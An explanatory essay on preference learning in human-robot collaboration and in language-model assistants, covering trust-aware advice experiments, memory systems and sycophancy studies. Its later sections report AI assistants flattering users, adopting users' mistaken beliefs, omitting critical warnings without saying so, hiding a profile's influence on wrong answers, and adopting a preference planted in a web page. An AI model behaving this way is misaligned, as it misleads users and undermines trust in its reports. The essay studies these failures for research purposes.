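A machine that has worked with many people doesn't have to learn about each new partner from scratch. Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) assumed in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* that most people follow one of a few strategies. In their task, an industrial robot holds a box while a person brushes its surface, and people differ in where and at what angle they want the box held.

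Fifteen people first demonstrated the job by telling the robot what to do. The researchers' program sorted recordings of these demonstrations into groups, each described by a table of how likely one action is to follow another. It assigned every recording to the table that made it most probable, recalculated the tables from the recordings assigned to them, and repeated this until nothing changed. It found four types, which differed in whether the box went left or right and whether the robot tilted and lowered it. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward function for each type. With a new partner, the robot only had to identify the person's type, which it could do from the first movements of their hand.

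Thirty other people did the job with the robot in three ways: commanding it by voice, working with it as it used the learned types, and working with it as it used types and rewards an expert wrote by hand. They agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used either set of types than when they commanded it. They also found it more responsive with the learned types than with the expert's, perhaps because the expert had grouped people only by where they ended up.

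Average completion times were 103 seconds with the learned types, 107 with voice commands and 111 with the expert's types, and these differences were not significant. A later analysis by position found that the learned types were significantly faster than voice commands in two of the four positions, where people struggled to work out how the box should move. In the far-left position, where a few simple movements were enough, voice commands were faster. Some participants preferred to stay in control, and those who gave commands quickly tended to like giving them.

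Sorting people into types saves time but leaves out anyone who doesn't fit. An earlier approach, which Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah introduced for robots in 2013, avoids this by having the partners practise each other's jobs. They called it *cross-training*, after a method for training human teams. The person shows the robot what they want it to do by playing its part, and sees what it expects of them when it plays theirs.

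Swapping roles could help reveal preferences about who does what, as in Zhao and colleagues' dishwasher example. A person who takes the robot's place would leave the glasses alone and unload the cutlery. Watching them do their own part does not directly provide this evidence. But the partners must be physically able to do each other's jobs, and Nikolaidis and colleagues note that learning a good model this way requires a lot of data.

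### Who gives way

So far, one partner has mostly learned while the other stayed the same. If both adjust, they can get in each other's way. Suppose the robot can hold each container out to the person or leave it on the table. The person prefers to take it from the robot, while the robot's reward favours the table because it drops fewer containers that way. Either method works if both use it, but they lose time if the robot holds out a container while the person looks for it on the table, or the reverse.

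On the first pizza, the person and the robot each follow their own preference and fail to match. If both then give way, the person looks at the table while the robot holds out the container, and they fail again. If each always copies what the other did last time, they will keep swapping methods and never match. The robot may infer from this alternation that the person has no preference, when the person has a clear one and is being considerate.

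A little stubbornness solves the problem. Let p be the probability that the person switches after a mismatch, and r the probability that the robot does. They will match next time if exactly one of them switches:

P(match) = p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)

| Person switches | Robot switches | Chance of matching next time | Average number of further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | They never match |
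| 90% | 90% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 1.2 |

The robot should therefore hold its position with a flexible person and give way to a stubborn one, so it has to identify which it is working with. In 2017, Nikolaidis and other colleagues had a robot estimate its partner's willingness to adapt as a single number. If the robot had a better way of doing the job, it could steer flexible people towards it and follow everyone else. van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024), in *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, cite this work as evidence that even such a simple model can make a robot a better partner.

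The robot can also use Bayes' rule to estimate how flexible its partner is. Suppose it thinks the person is equally likely to be flexible, switching 80% of the time, or inflexible, switching 20% of the time. If the person keeps to their own method after one disagreement, the probability that they are flexible falls from 50% to 20%. After a second, it is 6%, and the robot should give way. But the robot has to cause disagreements to get this evidence, and it can't tell from them why the person didn't switch. The person may dislike change in general, or may care a great deal about this particular choice and be easy-going about everything else.

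### A settled habit can hide a preference

Partners can also match every time and still be wrong about each other. Suppose now that handing over is worth 3 to each of them, using the table is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth nothing. On the first night, the person has flour on their hands and lets the robot put everything on the table. The robot takes this for a preference and uses the table again. The person then assumes that the robot works best that way.

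From then on, neither has a reason to change, even though they have settled on a convention that neither prefers. If the person thinks the robot will use the table with probability q, then using the table is worth 2q to them and reaching for a handover is worth 3(1 − q), so the table is the better choice whenever q is above 60%. The robot can make the same calculation about the person, and each night makes both more confident that the other will use the table.

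This also affects what the robot can learn. Suppose the person could be one of two types. One values a handover at 3 and the table at 2, and the other has these values reversed. The robot starts with even odds on the two types, assumes β = 1, and then sees the person use the table five nights in a row.

| What the robot assumes about the person | How much each night multiplies the odds of "prefers the table" | Probability after five nights |
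|---|---|---|
| They choose freely between the two methods | 2.7 | 99% |
| They are 90% sure that the robot will use the table | 1.13 | 65% |

A robot that ignores the person's expectations becomes almost certain of something false. A robot that accounts for them still leans toward the wrong conclusion, but only slightly, because almost anybody would go along with the table in those circumstances. Five smooth nights show that the partners can predict each other, but they show very little about what either would choose if the other were willing to follow.

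To find that out, the robot has to make both options possible. It could wait with the container above the table until the person either reaches for it or clears a space. It could also explain its choice, as the scouts did in Yuan and colleagues' game. If the robot says it is using the table because the person seems to prefer that, the person can correct a mistake they would never have noticed from its behaviour.

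The experiment by van der Spaa and colleagues shows how a machine can coordinate well without learning preferences. A person and a robot arm carried a clothes hanger together between three hanging points. The robot did not know where the person was going, or the order in which they liked to move the hanger across, lower it and turn it. The 24 participants, aged 19 to 77, made nine trips with each of two versions of the robot.

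One version, the Imitator, repeated whatever the person last did from the same starting point. The other, the Learner, used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to estimate a reward function that depended on the destination, and updated it after every trip. The Learner received a penalty of 1 for a wrong move and 0.33 for waiting when it could have helped. If only these penalties count, it should move when it is more than 67% sure the move is right. At a fork between two equally likely destinations, it is 50% sure, so it waits for the person to choose.

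The third trip repeated the first exactly, and the Imitator, which had no model of preferences, made more correct moves on it than the Learner. But on most trips with a new destination or starting point, the Learner made more correct moves, and it never made more wrong ones. Participants said that the Learner made the task easier (p = 0.006) and better understood where they wanted to go (p = 0.007) and how they wanted to do it (p = 0.035). They did not push any less hard with the Learner, perhaps because many of them disliked the robot's straight, slow movements in both versions.

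Van der Spaa and colleagues told participants to keep to the order they had chosen, whatever the robot did. This let the researchers check the robot's moves against a fixed preference, but it also removed most of the mutual adaptation that the same people would show at home. Some adaptation still occurred. One route was physically hard to follow in a straight line, and in every recorded case people went by way of another point first. The Learner counted the detour as evidence about their preferences and lowered its confidence that they liked to move straight across.

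## What trust does to the inference, and what adapting does to trust

In the examples so far, people mostly made their own decisions, and the machine treated those decisions as evidence of what they wanted. This works less well once the machine gives advice. Someone may follow the advice because they agree with it or just because they trust the machine, and only agreement is evidence of their preferences.

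Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with a search task in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. A soldier searches a series of buildings, some of which contain a threat. A drone scans each building and estimates the danger, and a machine then advises the soldier whether to send in an armoured robot first. The robot fully protects the soldier but takes time to deploy. The soldier makes the final decision, and people differ in how much time they would give up for safety.

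### Accepting advice from trust or from agreement

The person's reward depends on a safety weight, w, between 0 and 1:

R = −w × health lost − (1 − w) × time lost

In the simulated version of the task, meeting a threat without protection reduces health by 10 units, and deploying the armoured robot always takes 10 units of time.

Trust, t, is also a number between 0 and 1. With probability t, the person follows the advice without weighing it up. Otherwise they choose for themselves by the Boltzmann rule, and may still end up doing what the machine advised. If p is the probability that their own choice would match the advice, then:

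P(accept) = t + (1 − t)p

P(refuse) = (1 − t)(1 − p)

The machine puts these probabilities into Bayes' rule to update its belief about w, as it would with any other action.

Suppose there is a 70% chance of a threat, and the machine assigns equal probability to the person's safety weight being 0.3 or 0.7. The rationality coefficient, which Bhat and colleagues write as κ, is 1. The machine advises against using the armoured robot. For someone with a weight of 0.7, the expected loss is 4.9 from going in unprotected and 3 from using the armoured robot, so without the advice they would go in unprotected 13% of the time. For someone with a weight of 0.3, the expected losses are 2.1 and 7, and they would go in unprotected 99% of the time.

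| Trust | Chance that the cautious person accepts | Belief in "0.7" after acceptance | Belief in "0.7" after refusal | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

A refusal raises the machine's belief from 0.50 to 0.99 at every level of trust in the table, because in this model only people who are choosing for themselves refuse. But trusting people rarely refuse, and the machine learns very little about their preferences when they accept. At a trust of 0.9, the machine needs about 23 acceptances to learn as much as it would from one acceptance at a trust of zero.

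A machine that leaves trust out of its model will treat every acceptance as a free choice. After a cautious but trusting person accepts the advice twice, the machine will put the probability that they would rather save time at about 98%, and it will keep sending them in unprotected. It can avoid this by asking people what they would do before it advises them. In the model, an answer given before any advice is as informative as a choice made at zero trust, although asking takes time.

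The model assumes that people who distrust the machine ignore its advice, whereas an earlier model assumed that they do the opposite of what the machine advises. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, note that a machine using the earlier model could "manipulate" people's trust unless its designers added an explicit reward for gaining trust. They expect the newer model to avoid this, but only if the machine and the person have the same values.

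Distrust can also look like a preference. In Zhao and colleagues' dishwasher example, the person unloads the glasses because they don't trust the robot with them. If the robot records this as a lasting preference, it may keep leaving the glasses to the person long after they would happily hand over the job.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) models drivers who repeatedly meet the same self-driving car. In the model, a driver's beliefs about the car determine how much they care about getting ahead compared with avoiding a collision. Drivers who think the car will give way drive more assertively. The same driver can therefore look impatient around a car that tends to give way and careful around one that doesn't.

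### How the advice changes trust

In the search task, trust also changes as the mission goes on. After each building, the person compares how the advised action turned out with how the alternative would have turned out. If the advised action was at least as good by their own weights, the advice counts as a success, and otherwise as a failure. Their average level of trust is then:

average trust = successes / (successes + failures)

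Each person starts with their own totals for successes and failures, and adds their own amount for each new success or failure. For example, someone who starts with both totals at 5 has a trust of 0.50. If a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2, one success raises their trust to 0.55, while one failure lowers it to 0.42.

People in this model judge advice by how it turned out, not by whether it was sensible given the odds. This helps explain why, in Bhat and colleagues' simulations, when the person and the machine had very different weights, trust fell sharply if threats were common (a 70% chance at each building) but much less if they were rare (30%). Suppose the machine's safety weight is 0.3 and the person's is 0.7. If the machine considers only the current building, it will never recommend the armoured robot. This advice looks right to the person whenever the building has no threat, which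 happens 70% of the time if threats are rare but only 30% of the time if they are common.

Matching a very cautious person's preferences can lower trust too. Suppose both partners have a safety weight of 0.95 and there is a 10% chance of a threat. Using the armoured robot carries a penalty of 0.5 and going in unprotected carries an average penalty of 0.95, so the machine recommends the robot, which the person would also choose. But nine times out of ten there is no threat, and the person concludes that the machine has wasted their time. In the simulations, trust was generally low when both partners were extremely cautious.

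Bhat and colleagues also compared a machine that adopted the person's weights as it learned them with one that always gave safety and time equal weight. The two machines showed no clear difference for people with safety weights below 0.5, because the armoured robot is never worth the time at those weights or at equal weights. People with higher safety weights kept trusting the adapting machine but lost trust in the other, especially when threats were common. Because the simulated people behaved as the machine assumed, these results follow from the model and needed testing with real people.

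### An experiment with 24 students

Bhat and colleagues turned the task into a video game and had 24 students play three missions of 40 buildings each. Players had 25 minutes per mission. Deploying the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, and players who met a threat without it lost 5 points of health. Threats were present in 23 of the 40 buildings, so the setting was high-risk. After every building, players used a slider to rate their trust in the machine's advice.

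Each player worked with a different machine in each mission, without knowing which one. One machine did not learn and assumed that the player shared its weights. Another learned the player's weights but used them only to predict the player's trust and choices, and based its advice on its own weights. The third learned the player's weights and adopted them as its own.

| Average result | Did not learn | Learned but kept its own weights | Adopted the player's weights |
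|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last building | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Advice accepted, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the machine (seven-point scale) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The machines differed significantly on every measure except team performance. The University of Michigan (2024) nevertheless announced in *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* that team performance improved. Players believed they had performed better with the machine that adopted their weights, but their scores do not establish that they had.

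Bhat and colleagues think performance was similar because players could see the threat level and the search times, which was usually enough for them to decide for themselves. Players made much the same choices whichever machine they had. The machine that adopted their weights learned to recommend what they were already going to do. This made the game less frustrating, but advice that matches what someone would have done anyway cannot improve their decisions. Chatbots that agree with their users raise a similar concern.

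The adapting machine was also compared with fairly weak alternatives. In their earlier report on 12 students, Bhat and colleagues explain that they set the other two machines' fixed weights from a starting guess that treated every safety weight as equally likely. That guess averages 0.5, but most people playing this game care more about health than time. The experiment therefore shows that adopting someone's weights is better than keeping weights that suit few people. The 12 students also trusted the adapting machine most, but data collection was still under way then, so they were probably among the 24.

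### Starting with a good guess

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports another experiment, in which 30 students used the same three kinds of machine. This time, the machines started with a guess, based on how earlier players had behaved, that leaned towards saving health.

Adapting no longer helped. Average trust was 0.73 for the machine that did not learn, 0.71 for the one that learned but kept its own weights, and 0.72 for the one that adopted the player's weights. Neither trust nor workload differed significantly. Performance was lowest with the adapting machine, at 55.8 compared with 61.5 and 60.3 for the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Players said they would rely less on the adapting machine than on the one that did not learn (3.7 compared with 4.3 on a seven-point scale,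 p = 0.012). Bhat and Shi suggest that the adapting machine's small adjustments made it harder to predict.

Participants trusted all three machines in this experiment more than even the best machine in the experiment with 24 students. The two groups were different people, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a good starting guess may matter more than anything the machine can learn in 40 buildings. That guess was unusually easy to make here because the earlier players were students from the same population. A machine for the general public would have to cover a much wider range of preferences, so it would have more to learn about each person.

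*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) also found that fine-tuning a machine assistant did not increase trust over the standard version. In the NASA simulation it used, where people handle several tasks at once, fine-tuning may have added mental strain when people were under pressure. The paper attributes part of the difficulty to the tension between personalizing a machine and keeping it predictable.

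### Predicting a partner and adopting their preferences

No direct replication of the search experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. In a related study, Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang analyzed games played by 38 people (in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Each person played seven pursuit games with a robot that expected its partner to be either cautious or willing to take risks. To encourage caution or risk-taking, Smith and Zhang told players that they faced either a high chance of a large penalty or a low chance of a small one. They excluded eight people who did not behave as encouraged.

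When the robot's model of its partner was wrong, the team earned less, completed fewer games successfully and took longer. Players also trusted the robot less, and their trust fell over time. The team took more risks if the player was cautious and fewer if the player was a risk-taker.

Unlike in the search task, misjudging the person clearly reduced performance. This may be because the robot was a player rather than an adviser. People can ignore bad advice, but they have to deal with the consequences when a partner runs the wrong way. The two studies also made different comparisons. A robot that wrongly expects a risk-taker has a specific false belief, whereas the fixed weights of the machines in the search task were only a poor compromise.

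A robot working with a person can benefit from knowing that person's preferences without adopting them. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), a person and a robot stacked cups into a tower. When the robot took people's attitudes to risk into account in predicting which cups they would take, the team finished faster and the robot's movements were shorter, because it got in the way less. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (2025), Smith and Zhang found that simulated teams also did better when an agent inferred its partner's attitude to risk than when it assumed the partner was rational.

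In the search task, the machine never had to keep out of the player's path or choose a different part of the job, so it had little opportunity to use its predictions this way. This may be why learning the player's weights without adopting them raised average trust only from 0.42 to 0.45.

### Whose weights the team should use

In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues describe matching a person's intentions and values as crucial for effective collaboration. Bhat and colleagues question this assumption, since the person's weights may not be the best ones for the task. In an assistance game the question can't arise, because the person's reward is the team's reward by definition. In the search task, the person and the machine each have their own reward function, and neither is correct.

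The experiment could not settle the question either, because Bhat and colleagues calculated performance from the weights that each player stated before the mission:

performance = w × % of health left + (1 − w) × % of time left

The experiment measured how well the missions went by the players' own standards, which may differ from those of whoever ordered the search. Suppose one mission ends with 60% of health and 30% of time left, and another with 40% of health and 60% of time. A player with a safety weight of 0.7 would score the missions at 51 and 46, and prefer the one that saved more health. A commander with a safety weight of 0.3 would score them at 39 and 54, and prefer the one that saved more time.

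Bhat and Shi mention a rehabilitation robot that must balance a patient's tolerance for pain against their long-term health. If it fully adopts the weights of a patient who hates pain, it may recommend exercises that are too gentle to help much. If it ignores those weights, the patient may stop using it. Bhat and colleagues suggest that a machine could aim for something between matching and ignoring a person's weights, but they have not tested this. Somebody would also have to decide how far the robot should depart from the patient's wishes, and the patient could hardly judge its advice without knowing that it departs from them.

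### Trust and warranted trust

The trust ratings in these experiments don't measure whether people were right to trust the machine. Trust is *warranted* to the extent that it matches how good the machine is at the job. Too little trust leads people to ignore useful advice, and too much leads them to follow bad advice. In the worked example above, a cautious person with a trust of 0.9 has a 91% chance of following advice that goes against their own preferences.

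A person's trust in a machine can change even if the machine does not. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), each robot's reliability is fixed, but people's trust in it also depends on how openly it communicates and on their own experience and general willingness to trust. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) found that people tended to trust a robot more when it expressed empathy more often (r = 0.53 on one trust scale and 0.65 on another) and when it used words such as "we" and "let's" (r = 0.50). These correlations don't prove that the robot's words caused the trust, but a designer could easily add such phrases to a robot that gives poor advice.

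Good results don't always increase trust either. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) found no significant linear relationship between the rewards a team earned and changes in people's trust. But in moderately demanding tasks, trust fell as the risk of failure rose, even when the team succeeded. Considering risk is more sensible than following the search model's hindsight rule, since a robot that nearly drops one glass may well drop the next.

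A robot can also plan its work to gain trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot that had to move bottles, a can and a glass began with the bottles, where a mistake mattered least, and left the glass until last. A robot that ignored trust started with the glass. In a test with 20 people, participants stepped in less often when the robot started with the bottles, and the team performed significantly better. If the robot can handle glass safely, this order prevents unnecessary interventions. But success with bottles is weak evidence that it can, and the same order could also lead people to trust a robot that breaks glasses.

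Even when people correctly expect a machine to behave a certain way, more trust can reduce task performance. Mun and colleagues point out that drivers often take advantage of a self-driving car that predictably gives way, for example by refusing to let it merge. In their study, controllers designed only to build trust performed worse at the task. Their own controller balanced trust against the car's influence over the driver. Drivers trusted it significantly more than controllers that relied on unpredictability, and it performed about as well. The trade-off may be weaker in a team, since teammates are not competing as drivers do for a gap.

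Researchers could test whether people's trust is warranted by mixing good and bad advice and counting how often people accept each. In the search experiment, players accepted about seven more pieces of advice per mission from the machine that adopted their weights. Bhat and colleagues counted all agreements together, so this figure does not show whether players had become better at spotting bad advice.

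## How AI assistants carry preferences from one task to the next

The machines described so far mostly learn about one kind of job. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude help the same person with many kinds, so a remark someone makes while planning dinner can affect the travel advice they get a month later. These assistants run on *language models*, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A language model ordinarily doesn't change while people use it, so whatever an assistant learns about a person has to reach the model as text with the next request, unless a developer trains the model further.

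### Four ways to keep a preference

Suppose someone is planning a meal with an assistant and writes, "Leave out the olives, my sister hates them." The simplest way to keep this remark is to send the whole conversation to the model again with each later request. The model then has both the remark and its reason, so it can work out that olives are fine on a pizza the person is making for themselves. But conversations grow quickly. In the study *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks and produced an average of 34,416 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word).

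A written profile is much shorter. A model reads past conversations and summarizes what seems to matter about the person, and the assistant adds this summary to later requests. Jain and colleagues built such profiles by processing 5,000 tokens at a time. The remark about olives might end up as "dislikes olives", which is wrong about the person and leaves out the sister.

A third kind of assistant extracts and stores many short notes from conversations, searches for the few that seem relevant to a new request, and inserts them into the text the model receives (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026, *Recalling Too Well*). It should retrieve the olive note when the user asks for a pizza recipe, but not when the user asks about tax.

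Finally, a developer can train the model further on one person's writing or choices. The model then becomes more likely to suggest recipes without olives, but the person has no note to find and delete. Jain and colleagues describe earlier research in which many participants found models trained on individuals' social media posts creepy or invasive.

None of these is much like the pizza robot's belief about reward weights. The robot becomes surer with each cheese-first pizza and less sure when the person starts with the sauce. A note such as "prefers cheese first" is the same after one pizza as after twenty. If the person then starts with the sauce, the assistant has to keep the note, delete it, or store another that contradicts it. No formula determines how much a note should affect an answer. But a note can record a reason or a condition, which the robot's eight weights cannot.

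### Learning from edits

People who write with an assistant often edit its drafts without explaining why. An assistant can learn from these edits by comparing its draft with the person's version, describing the difference in words ("prefers short sentences"), and using that description the next time it writes something similar.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) tested this kind of learning on summaries and emails. The language model GPT-4 played the user, whose preferences depended on where each document came from. The assistant wasn't told the source, so it had to work out from the text which preferences applied. The main measure was the total number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced over all the rounds. If we count words instead of tokens and ignore capitals, changing "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon" to "Meeting Tuesday noon" takes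 four deletions. As an assistant learns the user's preferences, its drafts should need fewer edits.

The simulated user edited a draft only if it violated a preference, so every edit was evidence of one. Real people also edit to correct facts, and they may accept a draft they dislike because they are in a hurry. The measure has a similar weakness, since it gives replacing a wrong date no more weight than replacing a word the person finds slightly stiff.

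Coding agents, which write software alongside a programmer, get the same kind of evidence whenever the programmer rewrites the agent's code. Many also load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. A programmer can write "use our own date functions" there once, instead of making the same edit every week. The file is in effect a profile that the programmer maintains by hand, so it is easy to check but includes only the preferences they have noticed and bothered to write down.

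### Remembering a preference and knowing when to use it

Some benchmarks test whether an assistant can recall what a person told it many conversations ago. In *Sycophancy is a design choice*, Zep, which sells a memory system, reports scores of 94.7% on the LoCoMo benchmark and 90.2% on LongMemEval. These are the seller's own figures, but they suggest that finding a stored fact is no longer the main difficulty.

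Deciding whether to use a preference is much harder. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models on 1,227 pairs of situations. The person's preference and request are the same in both situations, but following the preference makes sense in only one. For example, someone who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee asks what to order at a market. Their wristband has plenty of credit in one situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

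The models received the preference along with 15 other notes about the person. In one test they chose from four replies, and in the other they wrote their own. A model succeeded on a pair of situations only if it responded suitably in both.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Followed the preference in both when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
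| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when picking from the four replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the person to skip the urn and go to another shop later. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may treat a stored preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it before considering whether it applies. A list of replies may help because it makes setting the preference aside an obvious option.

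Searching for notes more carefully would not solve this problem, because the coffee preference is relevant to the request in both situations. A relevance filter that Lu and colleagues tried marked the preference as relevant in both situations in 98.6% of the pairs.

The percentages for written answers are a little hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered two possibilities without choosing, such as one suggestion for eating alone and another for eating with company, though such a reply can be sensible in everyday use. Language models also wrote the situations and graded the answers. Still, the gap between choosing an answer and writing one is far too large for a few debatable pairs to explain, and people normally ask assistants for written answers.

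Creative requests raise a similar problem. An earlier workshop version of *Recalling Too Well* reported that creative answers matched irrelevant stored preferences 87–91% of the time with memory systems, compared with 47–55% when the model received the past conversation instead. Zep objects that this measure counts recommending someone's favourite dystopian novel as a failure, even when they ask for a dystopian novel. It adds that the paper's figures for Zep's own system were only 57–58%.

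### Agreement and mirrored views

An assistant that knows more about a person can also become more *sycophantic*, agreeing with or flattering them when it shouldn't. Jain and colleagues tested this with the conversations their 38 students had over two weeks, an average of 90 queries each. They asked five models from 2025 for personal advice, using ten requests adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not hint that the person had done anything wrong.

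With no information about the student, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36%, and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. Adding a written profile of the student raised these rates by 45, 33 and 16 percentage points, respectively, while adding the student's conversations raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised the rate by 25 points and the profile made no significant difference, but Jain and colleagues had to discard 38% of the conversations for this model because it responded with gibberish. Neither the profile nor the conversations significantly changed the rate for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models.

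The conversations contained more information than the profiles but usually had less effect, so models don't necessarily flatter people more as they get to know them. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information. Even conversations with no connection to the student raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

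Jain and colleagues also studied whether models mirror people's political views. Two of the models explained policies on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations, and the student compared the explanations. Access to the conversations moved the explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Students judged that Claude Sonnet 4 had understood their politics at least somewhat accurately in 45% of cases, and GPT 4.1 Mini in 71%. A model therefore seems to need some knowledge of a person to mirror their views, but not to agree with them excessively.

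Whether this mirroring is a fault depends on the task. Someone drafting a letter to a politician would want it to reflect their own views, but someone trying to understand a policy might not want the explanation to do so. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgments and debates. They found that personalization made the models more emotionally aligned with the user, but its effect on the models' independence of judgment depended on the role they were playing.

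### Notes that leave out the correction

Storing what people say can also preserve their mistakes. Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer give the example of someone who insists that a knee normally bends no further than 115 degrees. The system stores this belief, and when the person later asks for the normal range, the model may answer 115 degrees instead of the correct 135.

Bensal and colleagues used language models to write conversations in which a person defends a mistaken view. They passed each conversation through one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) and then asked a model a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly with no context switched to the person's mistaken answer.

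On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 switched 4.9% of the time when it received the full conversation and 6.4–7.8% of the time when it received notes from a memory system. On moral questions, it switched 6.1% of the time with the full conversation and 17–41% with notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest relative increase, from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0 on moral questions. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) highlights this 25-fold rise.

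The results on moral questions are weaker evidence of error than they seem, because some answers scored as sycophantic are defensible uses of the person's values. In one question, a bully demands everyone's lunch money. The answer scored as correct is that Sam should stand up to him, and the one scored as mistaken is that Sam should leave the room. Someone who has said that it is safer to avoid confrontation could reasonably want an assistant to recommend leaving. The science and medical questions have clearer answers, and the increases there were much smaller, at most 17.9% for any model and memory system.

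Part of the problem seems to be that Mem0 and MemOS extract notes mainly from what the user wrote, so they can lose the assistant's corrections. On the moral questions, when the original assistant challenged the user instead of agreeing, Zep's rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but Mem0's fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

Zep blames Mem0's extraction method too, but also argues that the experiment partly measured obedience, because it told models to answer "solely" from the stored notes. Zep found that instruction in the workshop version. The instructions that Bensal and colleagues print for these questions in the longer paper don't include it. In their tests, the wording around the notes made some difference, but the content of the notes made more.

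Bensal and colleagues then tried three changes to Mem0. The table shows the results on the moral questions and the accuracy on a multiple-choice recall test.

| Change | Switched to the person's mistaken answer | Accuracy on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that notes may be opinions or mistakes | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract notes from both sides of the conversation | 20.3% | 75.2% |
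| Replace the notes with a summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary did best on both measures, but it has no method for reconciling new information with old summaries. This could matter a great deal after a year of conversations, though it matters little after a single short one.

A second paper from Writer, *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), tested models on financial questions while giving them a profile of a user whose beliefs or preferences contradicted the right answer. On one set of questions about company filings, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. Neutral information had little effect. Using another model to filter out the misleading preferences restored accuracy only to 67% and 61%. Because the profiles were deliberately misleading, these figures show how much stored preferences can reduce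 accuracy, but not how often they do.

People can correct such errors more easily if the assistant tells them which preference it used. In a harder test, models searched for documents themselves and received the profile as they would from a memory system. Writer says that most models failed to acknowledge the profile's influence in over 90% of their wrong answers. But the paper's figures show this for only four of the eight models, which is still a serious problem.

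A stored preference can cause harm even when it is accurate. Someone who tells an assistant to keep its answers short presumably doesn't want it to omit a warning that would change their decision. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested 100 scenarios and found that a stored preference for short answers led models to leave out critical information, usually without telling the user. The effect varied widely between models. Gemini and DeepSeek even adopted such a preference from a single line the researchers planted in a web page, so an assistant may act on a preference its user never expressed.

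### Old notes and other people's preferences

Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* gives everyday examples of these problems, in which a chatbot's notes were true but it used them in the wrong places. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would stop including his wife in travel plans. It then connected his busy schedule and a bad day at work to the divorce. It also brought up his diet when he asked about restaurants on holiday, where he didn't intend to follow it.

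Other notes become false when the user's circumstances change. Someone who was training for a marathon six months ago may since have torn a ligament, and the assistant will keep suggesting meal plans for a very active person until they mention it. A note can also be about someone else, like the one about the sister's olives. Google gives the hypothetical example of a system that finds hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and concludes that he loves golf, when he only goes there for his son. Inverse reinforcement learning would make the same mistake if it didn't account for his son. These examples don't show how often notes go wrong.

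### What the remedies cost

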